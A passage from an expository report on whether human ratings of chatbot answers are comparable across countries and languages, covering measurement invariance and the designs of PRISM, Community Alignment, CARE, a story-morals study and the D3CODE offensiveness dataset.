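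Bratt applied alignment to the European Social Survey's questions about trust. Fewer than 20% of the parameters stood out as different between countries for trust in other people, compared with 20% to 41% for trust in politics, depending on the year. The parameters that stood out changed considerably from one survey round to the next, even among the same 12 countries. Some apparent cultural differences in a single dataset are therefore probably due to chance in the sample.

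### Why one overall score isn't enough

With a single overall score per answer, none of these tests can examine how raters turned their judgement into a score. For one item, the model implies

$$\text{average score} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{average judgement}$$

The German average of 65 could be 35 + 10 × 3, 25 + 10 × 4, or 45 + 5 × 4. Adding more German raters wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

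Three items are just enough to start testing. They supply nine numbers in each country: three averages, three variances and three covariances, which measure how the items vary together. The unrestricted model also has nine unknowns per country (three intercepts, three loadings and three error variances), so it fits perfectly whatever the data, and testing the structure itself takes a fourth item or a second construct. Making the loadings equal in two countries removes three unknowns and adds one, because the spread of judgements may now differ between the countries. The model can then fail to fit the data in two ways. Making the intercepts equal as well removes another three unknowns and adds one for the difference in average judgement, which brings the total to four ways.

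The first requirement is therefore several items for each construct, which Ghafouri and colleagues also list among the data needed to detect differences in interpretation. To measure helpfulness, a developer could ask whether the answer dealt with the question, whether the user could act on it and whether it saved effort. The items must also measure the same construct. Three questions about information and one about comfort would mix two.

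The questions must also be the same for each group, and preferably the answers that people judge, since a statement like "I could act on this" might work differently for recipes than for tax advice. Each group also needs enough raters. A recent Chinese–English comparison, described below, used 200 people per language.

Developers sometimes have only one score per answer from each rater, but many answers that everybody rated, as with the prompts in PluriHarms. They could treat each prompt as an item and the rater's general readiness to see harm as the underlying quantity. They could then find prompts that one group scores unusually high or low compared with the other prompts. But if one group scored everything higher, they still couldn't tell whether its members were more worried about harm or just used higher numbers.

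### Biases that affect every item

This last problem remains even with several items per construct. Suppose a habit of generous scoring raises a country's scores on every item in proportion to the item's loading:

$$\tau_j + \lambda_j\eta + \lambda_j d = \tau_j + \lambda_j(\eta + d)$$

The right-hand side describes a country with no such habit whose people judge the answer more favourably by $d$. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the scale passes the test for scalar invariance and the researcher reports a difference in opinion. If all loadings are equal, a habit of adding the same number of points to every item is enough to produce this result. Detecting the habit requires outside evidence, such as anchoring vignettes, which are fixed descriptions that everybody rates.

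Bratt found what looks like a real case in the European Social Survey. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round let people complete the questionnaire themselves, while the others kept interviewers. In those nine countries, reported trust was much lower than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more agreeable answers to an interviewer. The alignment test did not detect the drop. Among 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, it flagged 6.9% of the parameters for trust in other people, compared with 7.6% in the previous round and 11.4% in the next. Countries chose their own method, so the pandemic may explain part of the drop, but the countries that kept interviewers had no such drop.

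### The nearest test on AI systems

Nobody seems to have published an invariance test in 2025 or 2026 that compares ratings of language-model answers across countries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses related methods to check whether language models judge hate speech more strictly when it concerns certain groups, but it compares models with human raters rather than comparing countries.

The closest study is *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 who had used the English version of the scale, most of them living in Europe. Each participant watched one of four videos of a scripted AI system and then rated it on ten items, such as "The system understood my needs", with sliders from 0 to 100. Two of the systems behaved empathically and two were plain apps.

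By the usual standard, the two groups' average scores on the scale could be compared. CFI fell by 0.003 at the metric step and 0.007 at the scalar step, both within Chen's limits, although RMSEA was slightly above 0.08 throughout. The two groups rated the empathic systems similarly, but Chinese participants rated the plain apps much higher than the other group did, with medians up to 52 points apart on the items about emotional responsiveness.

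Chinese participants gave plain apps, such as an office app, higher empathy scores, but Schmidmaier and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the cultural difference because other factors could have contributed. They cite research in which Chinese respondents were less likely than British ones to choose the most negative answers but equally likely to choose the most positive. This habit would raise the scores of the plain apps but not the others, which matches the data. It would also affect all the items together, and an invariance test can miss that kind of bias. The two groups also came from different recruitment companies, and the researchers did not separately measure how people used the sliders.

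Only 50 people per language rated each video, so the test pooled the ratings of all four systems and can't show whether the items worked equally well for each one.

### Is invariance necessary?

On the strict view, researchers shouldn't compare groups until a scale has passed a test of invariance. The editorial *Advancing measurement validity in clinical and dynamic psychology* calls invariance "a precondition for any group comparison, not an optional refinement", and gives the example of a diagnostic cut-off that misclassifies different groups in different ways.

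Scales often fail, however, and critics dispute what the failures mean. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes* that a main cause is that scales have ends. If nearly everyone in a country gives an answer between 95 and 100, the answers vary little, so the estimated loadings and intercepts can differ from those elsewhere even if people understand the question the same way. This is a good reason not to read every failure as a difference in meaning. It doesn't make the averages comparable, though, because two countries with scores near 100 might differ in opinion in ways the slider can't record.

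Welzel and colleagues also question the factor model itself, in which one underlying judgement causes all the answers, so the items should correlate. But a researcher can add up someone's beer and wine consumption without expecting beer drinkers to drink more wine. Helpfulness may likewise be a total of accuracy, clarity and tact, which needn't go together. If so, a poor fit is weak evidence about whether the total is useful. The developer must still show that people in each country would include the same qualities and give them similar weight.

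The argument that errors cancel out in national averages holds only for random errors. Averaging doesn't remove errors that come from shared habits, such as overstating one's height on dating websites.

Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke object to treating a statistical test as proof of comparability. In a passage that Bratt quotes, they write that it "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". The European Social Survey case supports their objection. They still consider the tests useful for understanding data quality.

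The most detailed recent challenge concerns the General System Justification Scale, eight statements about whether society is fair. Vesper, in *Is use of the general system justification scale*, reports that the scale didn't reach scalar invariance in data from 30 countries and concludes that comparing national averages isn't warranted. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) reanalyses the same data and defends the comparison. Its three authors include John Jost, who helped create the scale. They argue that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, for example for jobs, where group differences are a nuisance, whereas research on culture sets out to study those differences.

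One proposed check is to compare national averages with outside facts. People should find their society fairer where it works better, and average scores did correlate with the quality of government, at about 0.60. Aligning the scores reduced the spread between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened this correlation. Alignment had less effect in Bratt's data on trust, where simple national averages and aligned scores correlated at about 0.98 or higher in every round.

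Defenders of invariance testing reply that the outside check assumes what it is supposed to prove. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2022) makes this point against Welzel, and *The mismeasure of comparability* uses a simulation to make it against the 2025 article. In the simulation, unequal intercepts made correlations between countries' scores and outside indicators weaker and less stable overall, but the effect depended on the direction of the bias. The correlation was inflated when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed when it ran the other way.

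Suppose people in three countries are equally satisfied with a chatbot, but different scoring habits produce average scores of 60, 70 and 80. If 20%, 30% and 40% of people in those countries, respectively, use chatbots at work, the average scores correlate perfectly with workplace use. A developer might mistake this for evidence that the scores measure satisfaction, even though satisfaction is the same in all three countries.

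Bratt takes a middle position, recommending the tests but accepting simple averages for describing countries when other methods give similar results. But methods can agree because they share a bias. In the tenth round of the survey, when some countries had stopped using interviewers, simple averages and aligned scores still correlated above 0.99, although both contained the same bias.

When ratings are used to train a language model, the strict side has the better argument, though passing its test doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable. A developer who pools ratings uses each person's score directly, which is closer to comparing job applicants than to studying how societies differ. If 70 means 3 in one country and 4 in another, the reward model learns something false about at least one of them. A check that doesn't depend on the same sliders would still help. For example, people could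 rate advice on how to claim unemployment benefits and then try to fill in the form.

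## Who rated what in PRISM and Community Alignment

Even if people in two countries use a scale the same way, their average scores aren't comparable when they scored different answers. The two main multinational preference datasets are PRISM and Community Alignment, a larger collection from Meta. Neither would be much help to the developer with the Brazilian and German averages, because PRISM has 17 participants born in Germany and one born in Brazil, and Community Alignment covers Brazil but not Germany. For the countries they do cover, the possible comparisons depend on who rated which answers.

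### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, raters from every group judge the same items. In a nested design, each rater or group judges its own. To see why this matters, write the average score that group $g$ gives to answer $j$ as

$$x_{gj} = a_j + c_g + d_{gj}$$

where $a_j$ is how good the answer is in the eyes of all groups together, $c_g$ is how far the group tends to score above or below the others, and $d_{gj}$ is how much the group likes this answer in particular.

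Suppose Brazilians score answer 1 and Germans score answer 2. The gap between their averages is

$$x_{B1} - x_{G2} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_B - c_G) + (d_{B1} - d_{G2})$$

This mixes a difference between the answers with two differences between the groups. If both groups score answer 1, the first bracket disappears. If they also both score answer 2, the researcher can subtract one gap from the other:

$$(x_{B1} - x_{G1}) - (x_{B2} - x_{G2}) = (d_{B1} - d_{G1}) - (d_{B2} - d_{G2})$$

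Suppose Brazilians give the advice about unemployment benefits 80 and Germans give it 65, but both give a recipe 60. A general German habit of scoring low can't explain the 15-point gap on the benefits answer, because the recipe has no gap. If the recipe scores were 60 and 45 instead, both answers would have the same gap, and habit could explain all of it. Comparing gaps this way works only if both groups rated the same answers and a habit shifts every score by the same number of points. It doesn't show whether the groups understood "helpful" the same way.

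### What PRISM's participants rated

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. Of the 1,500 people who took the opening survey, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with the models.

Participants were asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something on which people in their community or country would disagree. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of the 21 models answered it. The participant then rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation.

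Kirk and colleagues did not define a good answer because they wanted participants to use their own standards, so one participant could rate answers on accuracy and another on politeness or politics.

Answers in PRISM are therefore nested almost entirely within individual participants, and country, topic and answer vary together. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered scores. If participants in one country asked more questions that models refused to answer, they would give lower scores on average, even while judging each answer as people elsewhere would.

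The same problem affects individuals. If one participant scores nearly everything around 70 and another nearly everything around 10, Kirk and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the second person is a harsh scorer or asks questions the models handle badly.

The 75 countries of birth are also unevenly represented. People born in the United States or the United Kingdom make up 42% of the sample, because Kirk and colleagues wanted samples from those two countries that resembled the census. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. The 60 born in Asia came from 15 countries, with at most nine from any one. Most had apparently left, since the only Asian countries outside the Middle East where participants lived were Japan, with 11 participants, and South Korea, with seven.

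### What the differences between regions could mean

Kirk and colleagues grouped about 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether people's backgrounds predicted which topics they chose. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region did. In a finer analysis, the researchers found clusters of prompts about gun laws from Americans, about Brexit and Scottish independence from British participants, and about treaties on indigenous rights from Australians and New Zealanders.

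These differences in what people asked don't necessarily mean that people differ in which answers they like. The instructions invited participants to raise whatever was controversial in their own country. The war between Israel and Hamas and the approach of Christmas also affected which topics they chose.

The rankings of models look more like evidence about taste. To compute them, Kirk and colleagues compared the opening answers within each conversation, and a model beat another if its answer scored more than five points higher. The ranking then models a hypothetical community that starts with any model as its favourite. The community repeatedly picks a challenger at random and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the favourite. Each model's final score is the share of time it spends as the favourite in the long run.

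Compared with the overall ranking, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. Generous or harsh scoring is unlikely to explain these shifts, because each comparison uses two scores from the same person. At most, people who use only a small part of the slider would produce more ties.

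Topics could produce such shifts, though. Suppose people everywhere prefer model P to model Q in 70% of conversations about recipes, and Q to P in 70% of conversations about politics. In a country where 80% of the conversations are about recipes and the rest about politics, P wins

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

or 62% of comparisons. In a country with the opposite mix it wins 38%. The ranking flips although nobody's taste differs.

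In PRISM, the model Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial matters but not in those without guidance, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern. Kirk and colleagues reduced the effect of conversation type by using only participants with equal numbers of each type, which left 1,246 people. But two people's "controversial" conversations can still be about very different things.

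Chance could also explain the seven-place shift in the Asian group's ranking. The 1,246 participants supplied an average of 168 comparisons per pair of models. A random 100 participants would supply about 14, and 60, the size of the Asian group, would supply about eight. With eight comparisons between two equally good models, the share of wins would typically differ from 50% by about 18 percentage points. A ranking is steadier than any one pair's result because it combines all 210 pairs, but when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models still came out roughly level. Showing that the shift reflects a regional difference would therefore require comparing it with the shifts in random groups of 60.

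### When people asked the same thing

Parts of PRISM are crossed by accident, because some participants wrote nearly the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of very similar prompts from different people, averaging just under four prompts each, which is roughly 1,000 of the 8,011 opening prompts. Many are greetings. Under the strictest definition of similarity, the two largest groups on serious subjects were about whether God exists and about abortion, with 14 prompts each.

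In 40 cases, different people rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and received the same offer of help gave it scores from 21 to 100. Three who asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes" scored it 71, 17 and 17. When one person scored two identical answers, the two scores differed by only about 6 points on average, although that person could usually see both answers at once.

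People disagree even when the topic and the answer are fixed, so topic can't be the only source of disagreement in PRISM. But these disagreements are between individuals, and 26 of the 40 cases had only two raters, far too few to compare countries. Two people from the same place can disagree about whether "yes" is a good answer to a question about God. They may also use the slider differently, or have seen better or worse answers alongside that one. PRISM's main findings about groups are all compatible with a cultural difference in taste, but none requires one.

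### Fixed answers in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate collections, a survey and a preference dataset. For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from 60, and chose one of four answers to each. Professional translators translated the survey into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the American SAT exam. Half of the Indian participants used Hindi and half used English.

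In this crossed design, a Brazilian and an Italian who saw the same prompt chose among the same answers, apart from the translation, so any difference between their choices can't come from what they asked or which model replied.

Zhang and colleagues designed the answers to differ in values. The prompts were everyday requests, such as for help with public speaking or gift ideas for a five-year-old niece. For each prompt, they asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for short answers reflecting different positions on one dimension of values. They picked three by hand, one from each end of the dimension and a balanced one. The fourth answer was the model's ordinary reply, generated without mentioning values in the instructions.

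In 70% of the sets, the answers differed on one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a say in decisions. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might wish them strength from their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

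Zhang and colleagues first ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country. Participants could write their own preferred answer if none of the options suited them. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out in what people chose and wrote, which partly protects against testing only the values the researchers had thought of.

The averages and spreads of people's choices were very similar in the five countries. With 3,000 people per country, chance is unlikely to have hidden a large gap between the averages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dimensions explain little of the variation between countries for everyday prompts, although Inglehart and Welzel found large national differences in answers to questions about God, abortion and national pride. The similarity is a reason not to predict people's taste in chatbot answers from general surveys of values.

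Countries differed widely, however, in how often people picked Llama's ordinary reply: Americans 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Everyone saw the same four options, so differences in topic can't explain the gap. Americans may like that style of answer more, or translation may have made the reply worse. Comparing Americans with the English-speaking half of the Indian sample is one way to check, since both groups read the original English.

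### What the 41% measures

In the survey's best-known result, the answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues placed each person on two dimensions, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression. For the first, they averaged the person's choices, counting a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1. They scored the second in the same way. They left out every case where the person had picked Llama's ordinary reply, because it usually leaned towards one end and would have skewed the results.

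They then had all 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer that people had seen. GPT-4o labelled the hand-picked answers correctly 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' positions were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that 41% of the people were at or above the lowest model position on both dimensions at once.

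The number therefore describes where people's choices lie on a map of values, not whether they were dissatisfied with the other 59% of answers. In the same survey, Americans chose an ordinary model reply 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks.

The individual positions also rest on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were split equally. The average American picked the ordinary reply 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per dimension once those cases are removed. If everyone were identical and equally likely to pick each of the three other replies, 37% of people would still average below 0.5 after three choices and look traditional, and another 37% would look secular-rational. The models' averages cover about 20 prompts per dimension, so they vary much less by chance.

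In this imaginary population of identical people, about 63% would be at 0.5 or above on each dimension, and about 40% on both. That is close to the published 41% if the models' lowest positions are just below 0.5, as the description of their answers suggests. People surely differ in their values, but neither the spread of individual scores nor the 41% is good evidence of how much. A better test would be whether someone who picks the traditional answer to one prompt tends to do so for others.

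### When the candidates are too alike

The survey's evidence about the models themselves is stronger. Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness, which they control with a setting called temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such answers contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording of the answers more than the values they express.

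If all four answers to a grieving person are secular, a religious rater has to choose among them on some other basis, perhaps length or warmth. The dataset then records a preference for a secular answer from someone who would have liked a prayer. This also limits comparisons between countries, because two populations with opposite views on religion could give identical ratings if all the answers they compared were secular.

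Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60% of the sets of four included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival-oriented one.

They also tested how this affects training. They took PRISM's opening prompts and replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which always chose the answer closest to one set of values, such as traditional values. They trained models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare each model with its untrained version. A result of 50% means no change. The table shows the results for a small Llama model trained with imitation followed by direct preference optimisation.

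| Value the judge preferred | PRISM's original answers | Answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 62% | 81% |

Answers written to differ did better than PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four training methods, two model sizes and the four values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, but this didn't make up for the lack of variety in the answers. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to about 50 words, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference, since new answers from Llama without the limit gave 49% for traditional values.

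This experiment uses no human judgements, so it doesn't show what PRISM's participants valued. But a judge that always applies the same value should be easier to learn from than people, who are less consistent. If a model barely learns the judge's preference from PRISM's answers, it is unlikely to learn a similar preference from human scores of those answers.

Having Llama write deliberately different answers also has limits. The answers depend on how Llama interprets "diverse values", so the traditional answer is one model's approximation of what a traditional person would like to hear. Four in ten sets still had no traditional answer.

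### The released comparisons

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build the second collection, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Annotators chose among four answers. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. As in PRISM, annotators had no common definition of a good answer.

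Community Alignment is partly crossed. Annotators started with prompts prepared by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote 1,146 in English and had them professionally translated. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, counting each language version as a separate prompt. Annotators then wrote their own prompts, and they also wrote every message after the first in the prepared conversations, so those parts of the dataset are as nested as PRISM.

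Annotators who speak different languages may also have rated different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe translating the prompts, but the answers came from Llama, which may have written them separately in French and Portuguese for French and Brazilian annotators. In the survey, some models' answers to the same prompts moved towards survival and traditional values when the language was Hindi. Researchers comparing countries should first check that the answers match, because if they don't, the shared prompts control only for the topic.

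The annotators were also less typical of their countries than the survey's participants were. All of them needed some English, because the task instructions were in English, and 69% of those in India were men. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that is better balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it still excludes people who speak no English.

### Native speakers judging answers about their own culture

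A nested design makes sense when rating requires local knowledge. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models give culturally appropriate answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese life, including proverbs, social norms and things that locals take for granted. A German rater could judge whether an answer about Japanese customs sounds polite, but not whether it is correct. If every group rated answers to every question, the ratings would partly measure how much each group knows about the others.

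Native speakers rated answers in their own language. Each language has its own set of questions, mostly about the local culture. Nine models answered each of the 3,490 questions, and the raters ranked the answers and scored them from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness.

The main team had two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers. Additional raters scored samples of the same answers and agreed closely with the main team, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. But Guo and colleagues could only measure agreement within each culture, so it is unclear whether Japanese and Arab raters mean the same thing by a 7. The additional Arab ratings all came from one person, so they are weak evidence of how widely people in Arab countries agree.

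The question sets also differ in difficulty. Native speakers could immediately answer 56% of the Chinese questions about language, proverbs and slang, but only 23% of the Japanese and 20% of the Arabic ones. In the study's tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B averaged 7.3 on Chinese culture, 4.6 on Arab culture and 3.8 on Japanese culture. GPT-4o scored each answer against a human reference, so differences between human raters aren't the main concern. The model is probably more accurate about China, where its developer is based, but the size of the gap also depends on how hard the questions are.

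CARE allows clear comparisons between models within one culture, since all nine models answered the same questions. A developer can use it to find out which model gives Japanese raters the most appropriate answers, but not whether the models serve Japanese users better than Arab users.

### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

In the most thoroughly crossed example, people interpreted stories. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages. They machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages, producing 196 texts, and had three people write a moral for each text. Because every language group read every story, a gloomy Hungarian novel couldn't make Hungarian readers seem gloomier than the others.

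Programs converted each of the 588 morals into numbers representing its meaning, and these numbers were compared for similarity. Morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 when their writers used different languages. When the writers used the same language, the average was only 0.011 higher, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Most of the variation was between individuals, whatever their language.

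Wu and Piper also ran a preference survey on five of the stories, in which readers made more than 2,100 choices between two morals. They independently varied whether a moral belonged to the story and whether its writer came from the reader's own country and language. Readers strongly preferred morals that belonged to the story and only slightly preferred those from their own culture. They preferred morals by GPT-4o to human ones in every condition, so a preference for polished writing may be stronger than both of these preferences.

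The study has only one story per country and three writers per text, so it can't describe any particular culture, and Wu and Piper warn against using it that way. Machine translation may also have removed some of what makes the stories distinctive. Wu and Piper found no sign of a difference in agreement between people who read a translation and people who read the original, but the study could have detected only a fairly large difference.

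### What each dataset can compare

| Dataset | Countries and language | Shared items | Criterion and scale | Can compare | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 75 countries of birth, 42% of participants from the US or UK; English | Few, and only by accident | No definition; slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1–100 | Topics people raise; models, within large groups | Countries' average scores; most individual countries |
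| Community Alignment survey | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; five languages | 60 prompts with fixed answers, nearly all translated | Own preference; one choice from four | How often people in each country pick each answer | How much people like an answer; values that no answer expresses |
| Community Alignment dataset | The same five countries and languages | Prepared prompts; answers may differ by language | Own opinion; one choice from four | People who judged the same answers in one language | Countries, unless the answers match |
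| CARE | Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures; three languages | Nine models, but separate questions for each culture | Cultural appropriateness; 1–10 | Models within one culture | Average ratings between cultures |
| Story morals | 14 countries; 14 languages | All 14 stories in every language | Written moral; choice between two morals | Agreement within and between languages | Individual cultures, with three writers per text |

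## Whether "offensive", "helpful" and "respectful" keep their meaning

When two groups disagree about what is offensive, helpful or respectful, they may share a concept but apply it differently. For example, two people may both call a remark offensive if it would humiliate someone, but disagree about which remarks would. The groups may instead use the same word for different concepts. For example, one person may count only insults as offensive, while another also counts blasphemy that insults nobody. If the groups share a concept, their scores contain information about local norms that a developer may want to keep.

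### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Offensiveness has the best direct evidence. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 4,554 English social media comments by 4,309 people in 21 countries, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents the dataset with further analyses. Each participant rated 35 comments, plus five harmless test messages. Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions, so the regions can be compared on the same comments.

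The researchers chose comments that people were likely to disagree about. Half had divided earlier raters, 40% mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation, and the rest used moral language. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much regions disagree about ordinary text.

On a scale starting at 0, average scores were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), both at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender or self-reported social status.

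Individuals differed far more than regions did. Individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in scores, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Since scores typically varied by about 1.3 points, individuals typically stood about 0.8 points above or below their country's average, while countries stood about 0.2 points from their region's. The regional differences were statistically significant mainly because there were so many ratings. The 39.5% includes rater severity, so it covers both people who take offence easily and people who tend to choose high numbers.

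Raters from the same region also agreed little with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Davani and colleagues found agreement of 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between North Americans and everyone else. In the Sinosphere, both figures were 0.09. So knowing where a rater lives helps very little in predicting which comments they will find offensive.

### Whether a definition narrowed the gap

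Half of the participants saw a note defining the top of the scale, extremely offensive language, as "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" that uses "fighting or hurtful words" to insult a person or group. The others relied on their own idea of offensiveness. If regions differ partly because people understand "offensive" differently, a common definition should bring their scores closer together.

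Davani and colleagues compared the regions separately in each half using the F statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation expected from chance. A value near 1 is no evidence of a difference. F was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, and they concluded that regional variation was lower when people had a definition.

The two numbers don't establish this, because F depends on more than the size of the gap. For two regions with $n$ raters each, whose averages differ by $d$ and whose individual scores have a standard deviation of $s$,

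$$F = \frac{n\,d^2}{2s^2}$$

With 250 raters per region, a gap of 0.4 points between regions and a standard deviation of 1 give an F statistic of 20. If the definition confuses some raters and the standard deviation rises to 1.15, F falls to about 15, although the gap is still 0.4 points.

The published F values differ by 3.7, but F also varies by chance. By a rough calculation, two F values of around 17 would typically differ by about 4 even if the true regional differences were identical in both halves.

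To test whether the definition narrowed the gap, researchers need to analyse both halves together and include an interaction:

$$\text{score} = m + r_g + b D + c_g D + e$$

Here $D$ is 1 for people who saw the definition and 0 for the others, $m$ is the overall average rating without the definition, and $r_g$ is the difference between region $g$'s average and $m$, also without the definition. The term $b$ is the definition's general effect, $c_g$ is its extra effect in region $g$, and $e$ is everything else. If the definition brought the regions' ratings closer together, $c_g$ would have the opposite sign to $r_g$. The test is whether the $c_g$ terms differ from zero by more than chance would produce.

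In a different analysis, Davani and colleagues controlled for whether participants had seen the definition. The F statistic for region barely changed, from 31.47 to 31.54. But this control assumes that the definition shifted the scores of everyone who saw it by the same amount. About half the participants saw it, so the adjustment could hardly have affected the regional differences, even if the definition narrowed them.

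Regional differences were still significant among people who had the definition, but different values may not explain all of the remaining gap. The definition covers only the top of the scale, so people still had to decide what separates a 1 from a 2. It also relies on words like "rude" and "hurtful", which may mean different things to different people. Some participants may have ignored the definition, and others may give high scores more readily regardless of the definition.

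Even a clear narrowing would be ambiguous, because raters may follow the definition they were given and be just as offended as before. For example, a person who finds blasphemy deeply offensive might give it a low score after reading that offensive language insults a person or group.

### Care, purity and offence

After rating the comments, participants completed a questionnaire of 36 statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Care is about avoiding harm to others, and purity is about avoiding physical or spiritual degradation. Davani and colleagues used the answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on an outcome occurs through another variable. For example, people in some regions might care more about purity and therefore find more comments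 offensive.

Care and purity were significant mediators, but their estimated effects (0.034 points for care and 0.007 for purity) were small compared with the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regional averages. These concerns also predicted differences between people in the same country. Someone who scored one point above their country's average for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points.

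A country's average level of care or purity did not significantly predict its offensiveness scores. For care, this may only reflect the small number of countries, because the estimated effect (0.27) was larger than the one for individuals.

Some of these links may reflect a response style, a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. People who choose high numbers on both scales would produce a link between morality and offence even if the two were unrelated. When Davani and colleagues sorted participants by their moral answers, one of the six resulting groups agreed most strongly with the statements about all six concerns. Most of its members came from India and Singapore, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. They may hold strong moral views on all six concerns, or they may have this response style. But if response style were the whole explanation, all six concerns should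 have been mediators, and only care and purity were.

The data from China are also odd, with an average offensiveness score below 0.6, compared with above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina. Davani and colleagues suggest this could reflect Chinese norms about language or an unusual group of raters. Two-thirds of the 176 Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, compared with at most half in any other country. In the Sinosphere, people who cared more about avoiding harm gave lower offensiveness scores, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. The researchers attribute this reversal to China.

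The quality check may have missed some careless low scores. Its five test messages were all harmless, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and the researchers removed anyone who marked one as even slightly offensive, so a careless rater who mostly clicks the lowest option would pass. The researchers also removed people who gave similar answers throughout or worked unusually fast or slowly, but a rater could avoid that by varying a few answers.

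The main regional differences remained when China was excluded, but other results were less stable. With China included, a country's cultural similarity to the United States did not significantly predict its offensiveness scores (p = 0.18). Without China, countries more similar to the United States had significantly lower scores (p = 0.005).

Participants could also choose "I do not understand this message". People who grew up speaking English used this option most. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Perhaps native speakers notice more easily that a comment refers to something they don't know, or people elsewhere are more reluctant to admit confusion. The researchers dropped these answers from the rest of the analysis. If a New Zealander admits to missing a reference and a Vietnamese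 rater guesses, only the guess is analyzed, so some of the regional gap in ratings could come from differences in how well people understood the comments.

### An insult to whom?

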